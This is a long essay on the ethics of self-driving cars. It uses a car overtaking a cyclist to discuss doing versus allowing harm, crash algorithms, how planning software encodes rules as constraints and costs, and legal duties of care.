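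Traditionally, a state must go to war with the right intention, and they extend this requirement to each soldier's conduct in battle. They also use an everyday example. Giving Mary flowers to cheer her up is generous, but giving her the same flowers to make her boyfriend jealous is spiteful. If a motive can change the moral value of giving flowers, it can presumably also change the moral value of killing someone.

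A self-driving car may also have to make a decision that kills someone. Purves, Jenkins and Strawser offer two reasons for treating cars more leniently than weapons. People build cars for a peaceful purpose, and cars rarely face lethal decisions, whereas weapons make them all the time. The three authors admit these reasons may fail. If so, they would accept that their objection also rules out cars, since they think any machine should meet a high standard before people let it make such decisions.

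Dombrovszki thinks the replies fail. He argues that enemy soldiers are legitimate targets in a just war, so only accidental killings of civilians should count against a weapon, which shrinks the difference in frequency. An army fighting a just war also has the good purpose of protecting civilians and restoring peace. He adds that commanders are responsible for what soldiers do, so perhaps only commanders need the right intention.

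His point about frequency begs the question, because Purves, Jenkins and Strawser object to killing even a legitimate target without moral reasons, so he can't leave those killings out of the count. Also, although a car rarely chooses between victims, its decisions affect somebody's chance of survival every time it overtakes a bicycle. If the objection covers risks as well as killings, it applies to cars constantly. His reply about purpose works better, because a weapon is meant to kill its target, while a car that kills a cyclist has failed.

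*Should Autonomous Weapons Need a Reason to Kill?* (2022) answers the objection differently. A machine that can't act for the right reasons can't act for the wrong ones either. Real soldiers will probably act for the right reasons but might not, so the paper argues that a machine is morally preferable to them as far as reasons for acting are concerned. Only ideal soldiers would be better. The argument applies fairly well to traffic, because some drivers pass close out of anger or impatience and software never does. However, a company's bad motives can still affect how its cars drive, for example if it reduced the passing gap from 1.5 m to 1.2 m to shorten journey times.

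The right-reasons objection is based on a real loss. When the woman waits behind the cyclist, she shows him a kind of respect he could thank her for, and he gets nothing like it from the car. But most cyclists would probably give up that respect for a lower chance of injury. Purves, Jenkins and Strawser regard the lack of right reasons as a serious consideration against using a machine, but one that a large enough gain in safety could outweigh.

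### Machines that maximise good outcomes

Talbot, Jenkins and Purves argue that robots are not agents because they lack consciousness. Woollard (2023) explains in *The New Trolley Problem* that their scale of agency runs from intentional human acts to natural disasters such as earthquakes, with machines nearer the earthquakes. People can judge an earthquake's effects as good or bad, but they cannot blame it or accuse it of neglecting a duty. Talbot, Jenkins and Purves conclude that if the same is true of machines, the best world is one in which machines produce the best total outcome, without regard for the limits that duties place on people.

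This could be bad for the cyclist. Suppose that a close pass has a one in ten million chance of killing him, that he has 40 years left to live, and that 20 people in the cars behind him would each save 17 seconds. Forty years is about 1.26 billion seconds, so the pass shortens his life by an expected 126 seconds, while the people behind save 340 seconds in total. A machine that only added up time would therefore pass him, giving no weight to his objection that nobody had asked him, and it might do the same for the next queue.

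Talbot and his co-authors deny that people may simply build such machines. They find it hard to see how a programmer who designs and deploys a machine that will kill Agatha does less wrong than one who kills her directly, because the programmer's intentional act clearly leads to her death. The programmer has duties even though the machine has none. But they think people might still permissibly build a maximising machine under certain kinds of uncertainty, even if morality includes duties that limit the pursuit of good outcomes.

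The inference about the best world assumes that when the agent disappears, every moral claim except those about outcomes disappears too. That would follow if duties concerned only agents, but a duty not to run someone over also concerns the person in the road, who is still there. The argument about Agatha is also narrower than it may seem, because it deals with programmers who deliberately make a machine violate somebody's rights. Woollard points out that Talbot and his co-authors don't make clear what they would say about programmers who merely fail to prevent a violation. Most close passes would probably happen this way.

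### Why doing harm is worse than allowing it

Woollard's reply begins with two cases about human beings. A poisonous snake has bitten Bob, who will die unless he reaches a hospital soon. In the first case, a boulder blocks the road, and Bob can get past only by pushing it down a slope where a man, Victor, is trapped. In the second, the boulder is already rolling towards Victor. Bob could stop it by driving his car into its path, but would then reach the hospital too late. Both lives are at stake in each case, yet most people think that Bob may not push the boulder in the first but may drive on in the second. The usual explanation is that pushing the boulder would do harm, whereas driving on would only allow it.

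On Woollard's account, Bob does harm if an unbroken chain of suitable facts connects his behaviour to the harm: he pushes the boulder, it rolls, and it hits Victor. When he drives on, his only connection to the death is that his car was not in the way. The difference matters because of what it takes for something to belong to a person. A laptop isn't really mine if anyone may use it whenever they like, or if I have to type out strangers' work on it whenever that would help them more than it would burden me. Similarly, people need constraints that stop others from interfering with their bodies, and permission to refuse when others could use their help. Neither protection is absolute, and Woollard thinks that people sometimes have to make substantial sacrifices in an emergency.

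Foot and Warren Quinn gave victim-centred defences of the doing/allowing distinction, in which a potential victim's right not to suffer interference is stronger than the right to aid. Samuel Scheffler's defence is agent-centred. He argues that people need the distinction to understand themselves as agents subject to norms. Woollard's own account is both victim-centred and agent-centred, because the constraint protects victims and the permission protects agents.

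Whether the constraint against doing harm is victim-centred or agent-centred matters when software replaces a driver. The cyclist still has the same body and rights, so a victim-centred constraint has a good chance of still applying. An agent-centred one may not, since the car need not have any understanding of itself. On a dual account, the constraint against doing harm could still apply while the permission to allow harm no longer applies.

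### Harm done through objects

The cyclist's unchanged rights don't quite settle the matter, because such rights normally protect people only against agents. Woollard's *What, if any, harm can a self-driving car do?* draws a comparison with rain and lightning, which can soak or kill a person without violating any constraint. A self-driving car is not much like either lightning or a human being.

However, people can do harm through objects, sometimes without moving. In a case that Quinn called Rescue III, a rescuer is on a train, on the way to save five people from imminent death, and sees a man trapped on the track ahead. The rescuer could stop the train by pulling a cord, but freeing the man would take too long to save the five. Quinn thought that a rescuer who lets the train continue does harm, because the rescuer controls the train and intends it to go forward to save the five.

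Woollard agrees with the verdict but doubts that control and intention explain it. If a log is rolling down a hill towards your enemy and you could stop it with a large stone, but you do nothing because you want it to hit him, you control whether it hits him and you intend the harm. Yet you seem only to have allowed the harm, however nasty that was. If instead your car skids towards a pedestrian and you are too frightened to swerve, you don't intend to hit anyone, but people would still say that you ran the pedestrian over. So control and intention together are neither enough nor necessary for doing harm rather than allowing it. Woollard suggests that people treat a car as an extension of its driver's body, so that the driver does whatever the car does.

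Nobody stands in that relation to a self-driving car. The passenger may be asleep, and the programmer may have left the company. Woollard thinks the question of who, if anyone, does what the car does may not have a correct answer yet, and that people may have to settle it by convention. They could treat some person as doing what the car does. Sven Nyholm's proposal might help here, since he regards a machine as a partner that defers to people, provided they can still change its settings and switch it off. Alternatively, people could treat the car itself as an agent for this purpose, even if it isn't one.

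Woollard argues that a convention can help support a moral constraint, since the rule about ordinary cars probably began partly as a convention and people now rely on it without noticing. The reason behind the constraint also limits how far a convention could extend it. A right not to be struck by clouds would be pointless unless it required other people to shield us from the weather, and then it would intrude on their lives and belongings. A right not to be run over by a self-driving car has neither problem, because someone designs and operates the car, and preventing it from hitting the cyclist doesn't give the cyclist any authority over other people's bodies.

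### Two journeys to hospital

Woollard uses two cases to show that some form of the constraint should cover self-driving cars. In Hospital Trolley, a driver is taking a passenger to hospital by trolley, and someone is trapped on the track. The delay will kill the passenger if the driver stops, but the trolley will crush the trapped person if the driver goes on. In Hospital Driverless Car, a self-driving car is carrying the patient down a road too narrow to swerve on, and a pedestrian is trapped in front of it. The car can stop or drive over the pedestrian.

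Woollard thinks that the trolley and the self-driving car must both stop. One person dies either way, so counting deaths can't explain why. The best explanation in the trolley case seems to be that continuing would do harm to the person on the track, while stopping would merely allow the passenger to die. The simplest explanation in the self-driving car case is the same, except that the car, rather than a driver, would do or allow the harm.

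The pair of cases is effective because the numbers are equal. Someone who wants machines to maximise good outcomes must either say that it makes no difference which person dies or find some further bad effect of driving on. There are such effects, since people would stay off the streets if cars ran over pedestrians whenever it was useful, and a car's software could be wrong about how urgently its passenger needs a doctor. A maximising machine might therefore stop too, so the cases don't refute Talbot and his co-authors outright. But these effects don't seem to be the main objection to driving over the pedestrian, which would still look wrong if the software were certain about the passenger and nobody would ever find out.

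Woollard's argument supports some constraint against cars doing harm, but it does not settle who breaks that constraint when a car kills someone. A manufacturer could accept the argument and still deny that it had done anything to a pedestrian killed by one of its cars.

### Whether a car may stand by

Human drivers are often free to let harm happen. Geoff Keeling describes a case in which a motorcyclist is skidding towards a crowd on the pavement. A self-driving car can either brake, in which case the motorcycle will kill the pedestrians, or accelerate into the motorcyclist, which would kill him but save the crowd. Keeling thinks the car is permitted to brake because requiring it to intervene would be too demanding.

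Woollard asks for whom the requirement would be too demanding. We can leave aside whether anyone may kill the motorcyclist at all, and suppose that the car is empty and so has no life of its own to lose. List thinks machines could be agents, but accepts that without consciousness they could have rights only so far as those rights served beings that matter for their own sake. It is hard to see whom a car's right to stay out of trouble would serve. The requirement isn't more demanding for the programmers either, since they have to decide what the car does in such situations anyway, and programming it to act isn't in itself more work than programming it not to. It could become too demanding if courts might hold them responsible for an unjust killing, or if the manoeuvre were technically hard to build without causing trouble elsewhere. If neither applied, Woollard sees no reason why a state couldn't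 require cars to prevent deaths whenever they can as a condition of using the roads.

The motorcyclist's death complicates this example, but a variation on the overtaking scene avoids that problem. In it, an oncoming van skids towards the cyclist, and the car behind him could drive into the gap and take the impact. Few people would require a human driver to do that. But if the car is empty, only the car would be wrecked, and owners have a much weaker claim to keep their property out of a rescue than to keep their bodies out of one. Copying a good human driver would then be a mistake, because she is allowed to stay back for her own protection.

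The answer changes again when the car has a passenger. The passenger doesn't have to do anything, so the rule can't be too demanding in the way it would be for a driver. But the car takes the passenger with it when it moves into the van's path. Woollard concludes that a permission to allow harm becomes a constraint against a particular way of doing harm, which is putting someone at risk inside an object used to save others. This resembles the doctrine of double effect, which holds that harm foreseen as a side effect can be permissible where the same harm used as a means is not. The resemblance isn't exact, because the car's weight stops the van and the passenger's body contributes nothing, so a rule about using people as a means might not protect the passenger.

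Antti Kauppinen would give passengers less protection. In a 2021 argument that Woollard discusses, he imagines an ordinary car heading for an innocent bystander. He argues that a neutral person who could redirect the car would have to do so, even if this killed the driver, because the driver is responsible for creating the danger. Kauppinen thinks that users of self-driving cars create danger in the same way, so programmers should shift risk from outsiders to users. Woollard agrees that responsibility for risk matters but thinks its effect may be less direct. It may also matter that the driver would count as killing the bystander, and people may see it that way partly because the driver created the risk.

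Kauppinen's rule is persuasive when the car caused the danger. If it has pulled out too early and must either brush the cyclist or scrape along a wall, the passenger should bear the risk. The rule is less persuasive in the case of the skidding van, because neither the passenger nor the car caused the skid. The rule also fits some passengers badly. A five-year-old in the back seat didn't choose to travel by car, and someone who hires a robotaxi because there is no bus had little choice.

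### People inside and outside the danger

Hübner and White (2018), in *Crash Algorithms for Autonomous Cars*, ask which people a car may take into account when it minimises harm in a crash. They start from Jan Gogoll and Julian Müller's argument that if buyers could choose their cars' settings, each would be safer with a selfish car, whatever the others chose. Everyone would then end up with selfish cars and be in more danger than if every car minimised harm. Gogoll and Müller therefore want one compulsory setting. They think a self-interested person, not knowing which position they will occupy in a future accident, should treat every position as equally likely and choose the rule that harms the fewest people.

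The economist John Harsanyi had used similar reasoning about the distribution of goods. If there are N positions, and Uᵢ is the value of being in position i, a person's expected utility is

EU = Σ (1/N · Uᵢ) = (Σ Uᵢ)/N

The right-hand side is average utility, so a person who maximises her own prospects will choose whatever is best for people on average. Suppose five people are in the road and one is at a café table on the pavement. Someone with an equal chance of being any of the six has a 5/6 chance of dying if the car stays on course and a 1/6 chance if it swerves into the café, so out of self-interest she would choose for it to swerve.

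Hübner and White find this unacceptable and compare it with John Harris's survival lottery. In that thought experiment, a computer picks a healthy person at random whenever doctors could save two or more patients with that person's organs. Everyone is more likely to live with the lottery than without it, but most people think that killing the healthy person would be wrong. The comparison is effective against Gogoll and Müller because their reasoning does not distinguish between a patient who is already dying and a person whom the doctors would have to kill.

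Hübner and White would therefore minimise harm among people who are involved in the danger and give special protection to those who are not. They offer two ways to tell these groups apart. Foot's distinction between negative and positive rights suggests that people are uninvolved if they would be unaffected unless the car acted. Their negative right not to be harmed normally outweighs other people's positive right to be rescued. Thomson instead thought that claims depend on circumstances. She imagined five railway workers who know the danger of their track and receive extra pay for it, and a picnicker on the other track whom the mayor has invited and assured of safety. If the mayor controls the trolley, the picnicker has a stronger claim against him than the five workers do. By this standard, people are uninvolved if they could reasonably expect to be safe where they were and hadn't accepted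 the risks of traffic.

Both versions protect the person in the café, but they differ on the cyclist. If the car could avoid a crash only by swerving into him, he is uninvolved on Foot's version, because he would have been fine if the car had stayed on course. He may well count as involved on Thomson's, because he has entered traffic and ought to know its dangers, and the car could then weigh his life against the others. Hübner and White don't choose between the versions or turn either into exact rules, so it is unclear whether the people most at risk from cars count as involved.

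Each version also has its own difficulty. Foot's depends on what would happen if the car took no action, which is hard to define for software that chooses a new path many times a second. On a bend, a car that stopped steering would leave the road and might hit the café that the rule is supposed to protect. Engineers could define inaction as staying in the lane and braking, but that would be another convention. Foot also held that the driver of the runaway tram has a negative duty to everyone on both tracks and should steer towards the smaller number. If the car is like her driver, her version gives the café no protection. Thomson's version seems unfair to cyclists, who accept some danger by riding on the road even though cars create most of it.

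Still, a ban on swerving onto pavements has a practical advantage over unrestricted harm minimisation. Hübner and White point out that a car with fixed limits is easier to predict, and its actions are easier to explain afterwards.

### How far to trust judgments about cases

Woollard's argument and Hübner and White's both rely on people's judgements about imagined cases, and decades of work on the trolley problem give some reason for caution about such judgements. Philosophers have looked for a principle that explains why most people accept steering the tram but reject pushing the man off the footbridge, and every proposal has met counterexamples. Joshua Greene found that most people approve of using a switch to drop the man through a trapdoor. It is hard to believe that morality forbids the push but permits the trapdoor. Shelley Kagan suspects that any principle that fitted all these judgements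 would be full of distinctions that nobody thinks important.

If people's reactions to trolley cases depend on something morally arbitrary, their reactions to car crashes may too, since the cases are so similar. Real crashes also involve uncertainty and the reactions of other road users, which are unlikely to make snap judgments more reliable. Designers would then learn mainly about method from trolley cases. They should give little weight to what seems right in a particular crash and rely on more general judgments, for example that a car shouldn't shift danger onto people who have chosen a less dangerous way to travel.

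That advice counts against programming a car with people's answers to a list of dilemmas. It is a weaker objection to Woollard, because the verdict on the pedestrian in the narrow road follows from the general idea that a person's body belongs to that person, which is plausible without any appeal to trolley cases. The protection for people in cafés has similar support. But general judgments don't end disagreement, since philosophers also dispute whether doing harm is worse than allowing it. They are also often too general to use. Almost everyone agrees that a car shouldn't endanger a cyclist to save its passenger a few seconds, but an engineer still has to decide whether the minimum passing distance should be 1.5 m or 2 m, and what the car should do when it can't keep that distance.

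## How planning software imitates duties

An engineer who sets the minimum gap to a cyclist at 1.5 m still has to decide how strictly the planner should keep to it. The planner could reject every path that comes closer, or it could count closeness as a drawback and weigh it against delay. Moral philosophers make a similar distinction between deontological theories, which hold that some acts are wrong even when they lead to better results, and consequentialist theories, which judge an act by its results alone. In *Implementable Ethics for Autonomous Vehicles*, Gerdes and Thornton (2016) argue that both ideas translate quite directly into the mathematics engineers already use to steer cars, with rules expressed as constraints and outcomes as costs.

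### Planning as optimisation

A planner works out the car's movements over a short period, typically about 10 seconds. It divides this period into N steps and solves a problem of the form

minimise J(x, u)

subject to x(k+1) = f(x(k), u(k)) and g(x(k), u(k)) ≤ 0 at every step k

Here x(k) is the car's state at step k (its position, heading and speed), and u(k) is the set of commands to the steering, brakes and throttle. The function f predicts how the car will respond to those commands. J is the cost function, which gives each possible path a number. Each constraint has a function g, which is positive when a path violates that constraint. The car carries out only the start of the best plan, and then the planner solves the problem again with new measurements. This method is called model predictive control.

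Gerdes and Thornton's basic cost function keeps a car on a desired path without jerking the wheel:

J = C₁ Σ e(i)² + C₂ Σ |δ(j+1) − δ(j)|

The error e(i) is the distance between the predicted and the desired path at step i, and δ(j) is the steering angle at step j. C₁ and C₂ are weights. Raising C₂ makes the steering gentler but lets the car drift further from the path.

A designer could put everything into J and give collisions an enormous cost. Gerdes and Thornton advise against this, partly because the calculation can become unstable when some costs are vastly larger than others, which may produce abrupt or extreme commands. They also think it obscures the priorities, since no amount of smooth steering makes up for hitting a pedestrian. A constraint avoids both problems. For the cyclist it would be

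1.5 − d(k) ≤ 0

where d(k) is the gap in metres while the car is alongside him. A path that leaves 1.6 m satisfies the constraint. The planner discards one that leaves 1.4 m, however much time it would save.

This assumes that the planner knows where everybody will be. Brookings describes a more realistic model, the partially observable Markov decision process. The software assigns probabilities to possible states of the road, updates them with each observation and chooses the actions with the best expected result over time. Thornton's *Autonomous vehicle motion planning with ethical considerations* (2018) applies this model to a pedestrian crossing. Her software set the car's acceleration based on the probability that a pedestrian would cross, and she tested it in a real car on a closed course. *Ethically Compliant Planning within Moral Communities*, by Nashed, Svegliato and Zilberstein,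 also addresses planning under uncertainty with constraints that encode ethical considerations.

Absolute rules are hard to apply under uncertainty. Somebody could always step out from behind a parked van, so a car that had to rule out every possible collision could never drive down a street. Designers must either accept a small probability of a collision or assume that other people will behave within reasonable limits. Either way, they have to set a numerical limit, even for the duty not to run anyone over.

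### Breaking a rule at a price

Constraints can also conflict. If a branch falls just ahead of the car, there may be no path that avoids the branch and also stays within the lane. Mathematicians call such a problem infeasible, and Gerdes and Thornton treat dilemma cases as infeasible problems. Most are harmless, but they become more common as designers add rules. The car still needs a steering command, so engineers introduce a slack variable s, the amount by which a path breaks the limit:

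minimise J + W·s

subject to 1.5 − d(k) ≤ s and s ≥ 0

W is the penalty for each metre of shortfall. A path that passes the cyclist at 1.2 m needs s = 0.3, so its penalty is 0.3W. If W is high enough, the planner breaks the limit only when it has no alternative, and then by as little as possible. At a lower W, it also breaks the limit to save time. The same formula can therefore represent a nearly absolute duty or a mild preference.

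*Incorporating Ethical Considerations Into Automated Vehicle Control* (2017), by Thornton, Pan, Erlien and Gerdes, treats duty-like rules as constraints and outcome-like aims as costs. In her thesis, Thornton reports experiments with a self-driving car on a two-lane road with a double yellow line and an obstacle in the car's lane. The steering software had to balance following its path, avoiding the obstacle and obeying traffic law. Thornton told New Atlas that the car has to stop completely if the line is a strict constraint. New Atlas reports that with softer settings, the car can cross the line but pass as close as possible to the obstacle, which keeps the offence small but makes the passenger very uncomfortable, or it can move well into the opposite lane to leave more room.

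Gerdes and Thornton's simulations add a hard shoulder. If the lane boundaries are strict, the car stops, and the car and obstacle block the road for everyone behind. In a passing zone, where the line has a low weight, the car passes on the left if nobody is coming. It can use the shoulder where poor visibility makes the opposite lane too dangerous.

These demonstrations show that the settings control what the car does, but not which setting a designer should choose. The obstacle in them is also not owed a safe distance. If it were a cyclist, the setting that keeps the car closest to its own lane would be the most dangerous.

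### What a centre line is worth

In the overtaking scene, the car can wait behind the cyclist, cross the line by 1.25 m to leave him the full gap, or stay in its lane and pass 0.25 m from him, which is 1.25 m too close. Suppose that waiting takes 17 seconds longer, as it did in the 2025 simulation of a car behind a cyclist, and that each second adds 1 to the cost. The table gives the cost of each path under four invented settings. "Hard" means that the planner may never break the rule.

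| Centre line | Gap to cyclist | Wait | Cross the line | Squeeze past | Planner's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | Hard | 17 | Forbidden | Forbidden | Wait |
| 10 per metre | Hard | 17 | 12.5 | Forbidden | Cross |
| 20 per metre | Hard | 17 | 25 | Forbidden | Wait |
| 20 per metre | 10 per metre | 17 | 25 | 12.5 | Squeeze past |

All four settings also include a hard constraint against collisions, so the car never crosses while the van is near. If the car drives at 14 m/s (about 50 km/h) and the cyclist at 5 m/s, the car gains 9 m on him every second. It needs about 4 seconds to gain the 36 m between a position well behind him and one well in front. In that time the car and a van at the same speed each cover 56 m, so the van is too near if it is less than 112 m away when the car starts to pass.

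In the third row, crossing the line counts the same as 25 seconds of waiting, so the same car would cross if the cyclist stayed in front for 40 seconds. A driver who reasoned this way would be treating the line as something to cross whenever the wait got long enough. In the fourth row, the designers gave more weight to the line than to the gap, so the car endangers the cyclist to stay on its own side of the road.

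The shape of the penalty also affects the car's path. Engineers often square the penalty, as in the e(i)² term above. If the line and the gap have equal weights and both penalties are squared, the path with the lowest total penalty splits the violation equally between the two rules. The car then crosses the line by 0.625 m and passes the cyclist at 0.875 m. No sensible driver would do this, because once she is over the line she gains almost nothing by staying close to the cyclist.

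The planning period can also change the result. A planner that looks 10 seconds ahead counts at most 10 seconds of delay. With the settings in the second row, it would compare 10 with 12.5 and wait. It would make the same comparison in the next cycle and could follow the bicycle for miles, unless its designers added an estimate of the delay beyond the planning period.

Engineers cannot determine by experiment how to weigh a metre of driving over the centre line against seconds of delay. Lin (2016), in *Why Ethics Matters for Autonomous Cars*, points out that such weights are values, which people have to stipulate and ideally agree on. Brookings concludes that it is absurd to treat the car as having a moral obligation, but reasonable to question the engineers who chose its objectives.

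### Ranking rules

When planning software weights its goals, a large enough gain in convenience can outweigh a serious violation. To prevent this, Andrea Censi and his co-authors proposed a strict ranking of rules in *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (2019). Each rule in a rulebook gives a path a score, which is zero if the path follows the rule and rises with the seriousness of the violation. The designers rank the rules. To choose between two paths, the software finds the highest-ranked rule on which their scores differ and takes the path with the lower score, regardless of the scores on lower-ranked rules.

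Suppose a car's rules for overtaking are, from most to least important, no collisions, a 1.5 m gap, no crossing of the centre line and no delay. Squeezing past breaks the second rule, crossing the line breaks the third and waiting breaks only the fourth, so the car waits, however long it takes. If the designers rank avoiding delay above not crossing the line, the car crosses as soon as the road is clear. They may also leave these two rules unranked relative to each other, in which case both waiting and crossing are acceptable and another part of the software has to choose.

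The method suits traffic law, which contains its own rankings. *Exceptional Driving Principles for Autonomous Vehicles* (D'Amato, Dancel and colleagues, 2022) cites the American Uniform Vehicle Code, a model for state laws, which forbids stopping on a pedestrian crossing except when necessary to avoid conflict with other traffic. The legal scholar Henry Prakken had earlier found that a machine could not apply conflicting Dutch traffic rules without explicit priorities.

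But a strict ranking gives tiny violations too much weight. If the rule requires a gap of 1.5 m, the car must accept any delay rather than pass a cyclist at 1.49 m, although its sensors may not measure the gap that precisely. Most people would also accept crossing the line more readily after a long wait than after a short one. Designers can account for this by ranking a rule such as "no delay of more than 60 seconds" above the rule against crossing the line, but then they are again deciding how much delay justifies a violation.

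Gerdes and Thornton propose a ranking for collisions, modelled on Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics. A car should not hit a pedestrian or cyclist. It should not hit another vehicle unless that is the only way to follow the first rule, and it should not hit any other object unless that is the only way to follow the first two. The rules refer to collisions rather than harm because software can classify objects much more reliably than it can predict injuries. As a result, the car would crash head-on into a family's car to avoid knocking a cyclist's elbow at walking pace. Gerdes and Thornton accept that the ranking will sometimes produce worse outcomes, and think that society might tolerate this in return for clarity. This is more plausible when the ranking leads to property damage than when it leads to a head-on crash.

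### Keeping a safe distance

A duty such as "don't follow too closely" needs a number before a planner can obey it, and the right number changes with speed. Shai Shalev-Shwartz, Shaked Shammah and Amnon Shashua of the driving-technology company Mobileye derived one from physics in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017). They called their system Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, or RSS. Its minimum following distance is

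d = v_r·ρ + ½a·ρ² + (v_r + a·ρ)²/(2b_r) − v_f²/(2b_f)

or zero if the result is negative. The speeds of the rear and front vehicles are v_r and v_f, and ρ is the rear vehicle's response time. The formula assumes the worst: the front vehicle suddenly brakes as hard as it can, at b_f, while the rear one accelerates at a until it responds. After that, the rear vehicle brakes at no less than b_r. The first three terms add up to the distance that the rear vehicle travels before it stops, and the last is the distance that the front vehicle travels.

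Suppose a car approaches the cyclist at 14 m/s while he rides at 5 m/s. Let ρ be 0.5 s, a 2 m/s², b_r 4 m/s² and b_f 5 m/s². Then

d = 7 + 0.25 + 28.1 − 2.5 = 32.9 m

Once the car has slowed to the cyclist's speed, the same formula gives 4.75 m. If the designers assume the car will brake at 8 m/s², as in an emergency stop, the 32.9 m shrinks to 18.8 m.

RSS also has a formula for sideways distance, based on how quickly two road users could drift together. Beside a cyclist riding steadily, the formula may well give less than 1.5 m, so a car in Germany would also need to apply the 1.5 m legal minimum.

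If everybody kept these distances and responded properly when somebody broke them, there would be no collisions. When others break the rules, RSS requires the car to avoid a crash if it can do so without getting too close to anyone else. When a collision is unavoidable, the car will still do something, even if nobody designed its response. In Stanford HAI's interview *Designing Ethical Self-Driving Cars* (2023), Gerdes objects that RSS does not explicitly cover such cases.

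### The legal duty of care

In 2016, Gerdes and Thornton suggested treating collision avoidance as a duty and traffic law as a cost, because people drive roughly that way. They roll through stop signs and cross double yellow lines to get around double-parked cars. By 2022, Gerdes had taken a stricter view in work with D'Amato and colleagues. They start from the social contract that drivers already have, which consists of the traffic code and the court decisions that interpret it. Its core is the duty of care, the legal obligation to take reasonable care not to harm other road users. On this view, meeting the duty of care to everyone is all that ethics requires of a car.

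D'Amato and colleagues turn this into a few principles. A car must maintain its duty of care to each road user and may not breach its duty to one person to resolve a conflict with another. It may break an explicit rule of the traffic code only to avoid or soften an imminent collision, when no lawful path would do so and following the rule would cause greater harm. Where the law leaves room for judgement, with words such as "practicable", the car may choose the path that keeps traffic moving, provided the risk is reasonable.

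The permission to break the code follows the defence of necessity. In Florida, for example, a defendant must show that the danger was real and imminent, that there was no reasonable alternative to breaking the law, and that the harm avoided was greater than the harm done. Courts have also interpreted particular rules. In *Leming v. Texas* (2016), the Texas Court of Criminal Appeals said that leaving a lane is not an offence if doing so is a prudent way to avoid a fallen branch or a cyclist who has strayed from the bike lane.

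| Situation on a road with a double yellow line | May the car cross? |
|---|---|
| A cyclist swerves in front of the car, braking won't prevent a collision and the opposite lane is empty | Yes, if it can return to its lane safely |
| The same, but crossing would bring the car too close to an oncoming vehicle | No, it brakes as hard as it can in its lane |
| A slow cyclist is ahead and the opposite lane is empty | No, unless the local code makes an exception |
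| A double-parked van blocks the lane, and the code allows crossing to avoid an obstruction | Yes, when it is reasonably safe |

D'Amato and colleagues put the principles into a planner by surrounding the car with three boundaries. The outermost marks the distance at which the car can respond to others without an uncomfortable manoeuvre. The next, the duty-of-care boundary, marks the smallest distance that still counts as reasonable care, and the innermost marks a collision. When the planner can't find a path that satisfies everything, it gives up comfort first. If somebody has crossed the duty-of-care boundary, the planner may stay too close to that person for a while, but it may not bring anybody else inside. It may break the traffic code only when it predicts a collision.

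This protects bystanders, as Hübner and White wanted, and the planner does not have to compare the value of people's lives. But the rule on oncoming vehicles is too strict, because it forbids the car to bring an oncoming driver inside the duty-of-care boundary even if the two cars would not touch. Suppose a pedestrian steps out and the car could swerve round her, missing an oncoming car by half a metre. Half a metre is presumably less than reasonable care requires, so the car must stay in its lane and hit her. The near miss would wrong the other driver far less than the crash would hurt the pedestrian. D'Amato and colleagues recognise that too large a boundary can rule out ways to avoid a crash, but their solution is to draw it carefully. They could also let the car accept a near miss to avoid a collision, though their planner would then have to weigh one person's risk against another's.

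The third row of the table conflicts with the view of several specialists whom Suryana and colleagues interviewed. Gerdes would answer that a developer who thinks a rule is pointless should raise it with the regulators. If self-driving cars obey the traffic code exactly, lawmakers can change how a whole fleet drives by changing a rule, which they have never managed with human drivers. That seems a good reason for engineers not to choose their own penalty for crossing a double yellow line. The law still doesn't settle every moral question, since engineers must choose the numbers for terms such as "reasonable".

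### Braking in a straight line

Davnall (2019) argues in *Solving the Single-Vehicle Self-Driving Car Trolley Problem* that a car in a dilemma case rarely has a moral choice to make, because physics favours braking in a straight line. Her argument concerns a well-maintained car that will hit something whether it swerves or not, with no other vehicle involved.

Tyres can produce only a limited force before they skid, and braking and steering both draw on it. Suppose a car is travelling at 14 m/s on a dry road where its tyres can change its velocity by at most 8 m/s every second. Somebody is standing 10 m ahead. If the car only brakes, it hits this person at

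√(14² − 2 × 8 × 10) = 6 m/s

or about 22 km/h. If it uses 6.4 m/s² for steering, only 4.8 m/s² is left for braking, since the two combine at right angles and 6.4² + 4.8² = 8². Over the same distance it slows to only 10 m/s, or 36 km/h, before it hits someone else. Davnall cites research in which a pedestrian's risk of death was more than five times as high at 50 km/h as at 30 km/h.

A swerving car is also more likely to skid or spin. If it spins, it may hit something side-on, which is worse for the people inside. Davnall quotes figures that put a driver's risk of death in a 30 mph impact at 3% from the front and 25% from the side. Pedestrians find a car that brakes in a straight line easier to predict. Justifying a swerve would require evidence that the people in front would suffer much more harm than those at the side, but the car's sensors can't reliably measure how frail people are or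 count people standing behind one another.

The argument is persuasive for the cases it was designed for, but these exclude the most important reason to swerve, which is that it may avoid a collision altogether. With the same tyres and an empty lane alongside, a car can move 2 m sideways and end up parallel to the road by accelerating sideways at 8 m/s² for half a second and then slowing its sideways movement for another half-second. This takes 1 second at any speed. At 14 m/s the car travels 14 m in that time, but it could have stopped in 12.25 m, so braking is better. At 28 m/s, about 100 km/h, the swerve takes 28 m and stopping takes 49 m. At that speed, a car that always braked would hit an obstacle 35 m ahead that it could have driven round. Real swerves take longer than this ideal one, which raises the speed at which they become worthwhile, but stopping distance still grows with the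 square of speed.

Davnall would be reluctant to have a car swerve even onto an empty verge, because the verge might hide a ditch or a bump. This caution is sensible for grass, but much less so for an empty lane that the car has been scanning for several seconds. She also says road law in many major jurisdictions supports a policy against swerving. Under the California jury instructions that D'Amato and colleagues cite, a driver's duty of ordinary care includes swerving when that is a reasonable way to avoid a collision.

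Lin notes that hard braking can be dangerous on wet roads or when another driver is tailgating. Davnall replies that rear-end collisions are usually mild and are the following driver's fault, but she admits that her solution is incomplete when several vehicles are involved. If a lorry is coming straight at the car, braking to a halt will do little to protect the passengers.

Straight-line braking is therefore a good default in towns, where speeds are low and people are close by. The public would also accept it fairly easily. In a study reported in Lab Manager's *To Crash or Swerve?*, people generally preferred the car to stay in its lane and make an emergency stop, even when this did not minimise the expected loss. They also judged staying in lane less harshly than swerving when the outcome was bad. But the default is itself a moral rule, because it puts the danger on whoever is in front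 of the car. It also doesn't settle how much room to leave a cyclist or how long to wait behind one.

### Exceptions, reasons and broken rules

A police officer at the scene of an accident waves traffic across a double yellow line. A human driver follows the signal even if she has never seen one given in such a place. A planner that treats the line as a hard constraint stops there unless its designers included an exception for police officers. A planner that treats it as a soft constraint may cross, but only because the penalty for waiting has grown larger than the penalty for crossing, and it would also have crossed if the officer had been signaling it to stop.

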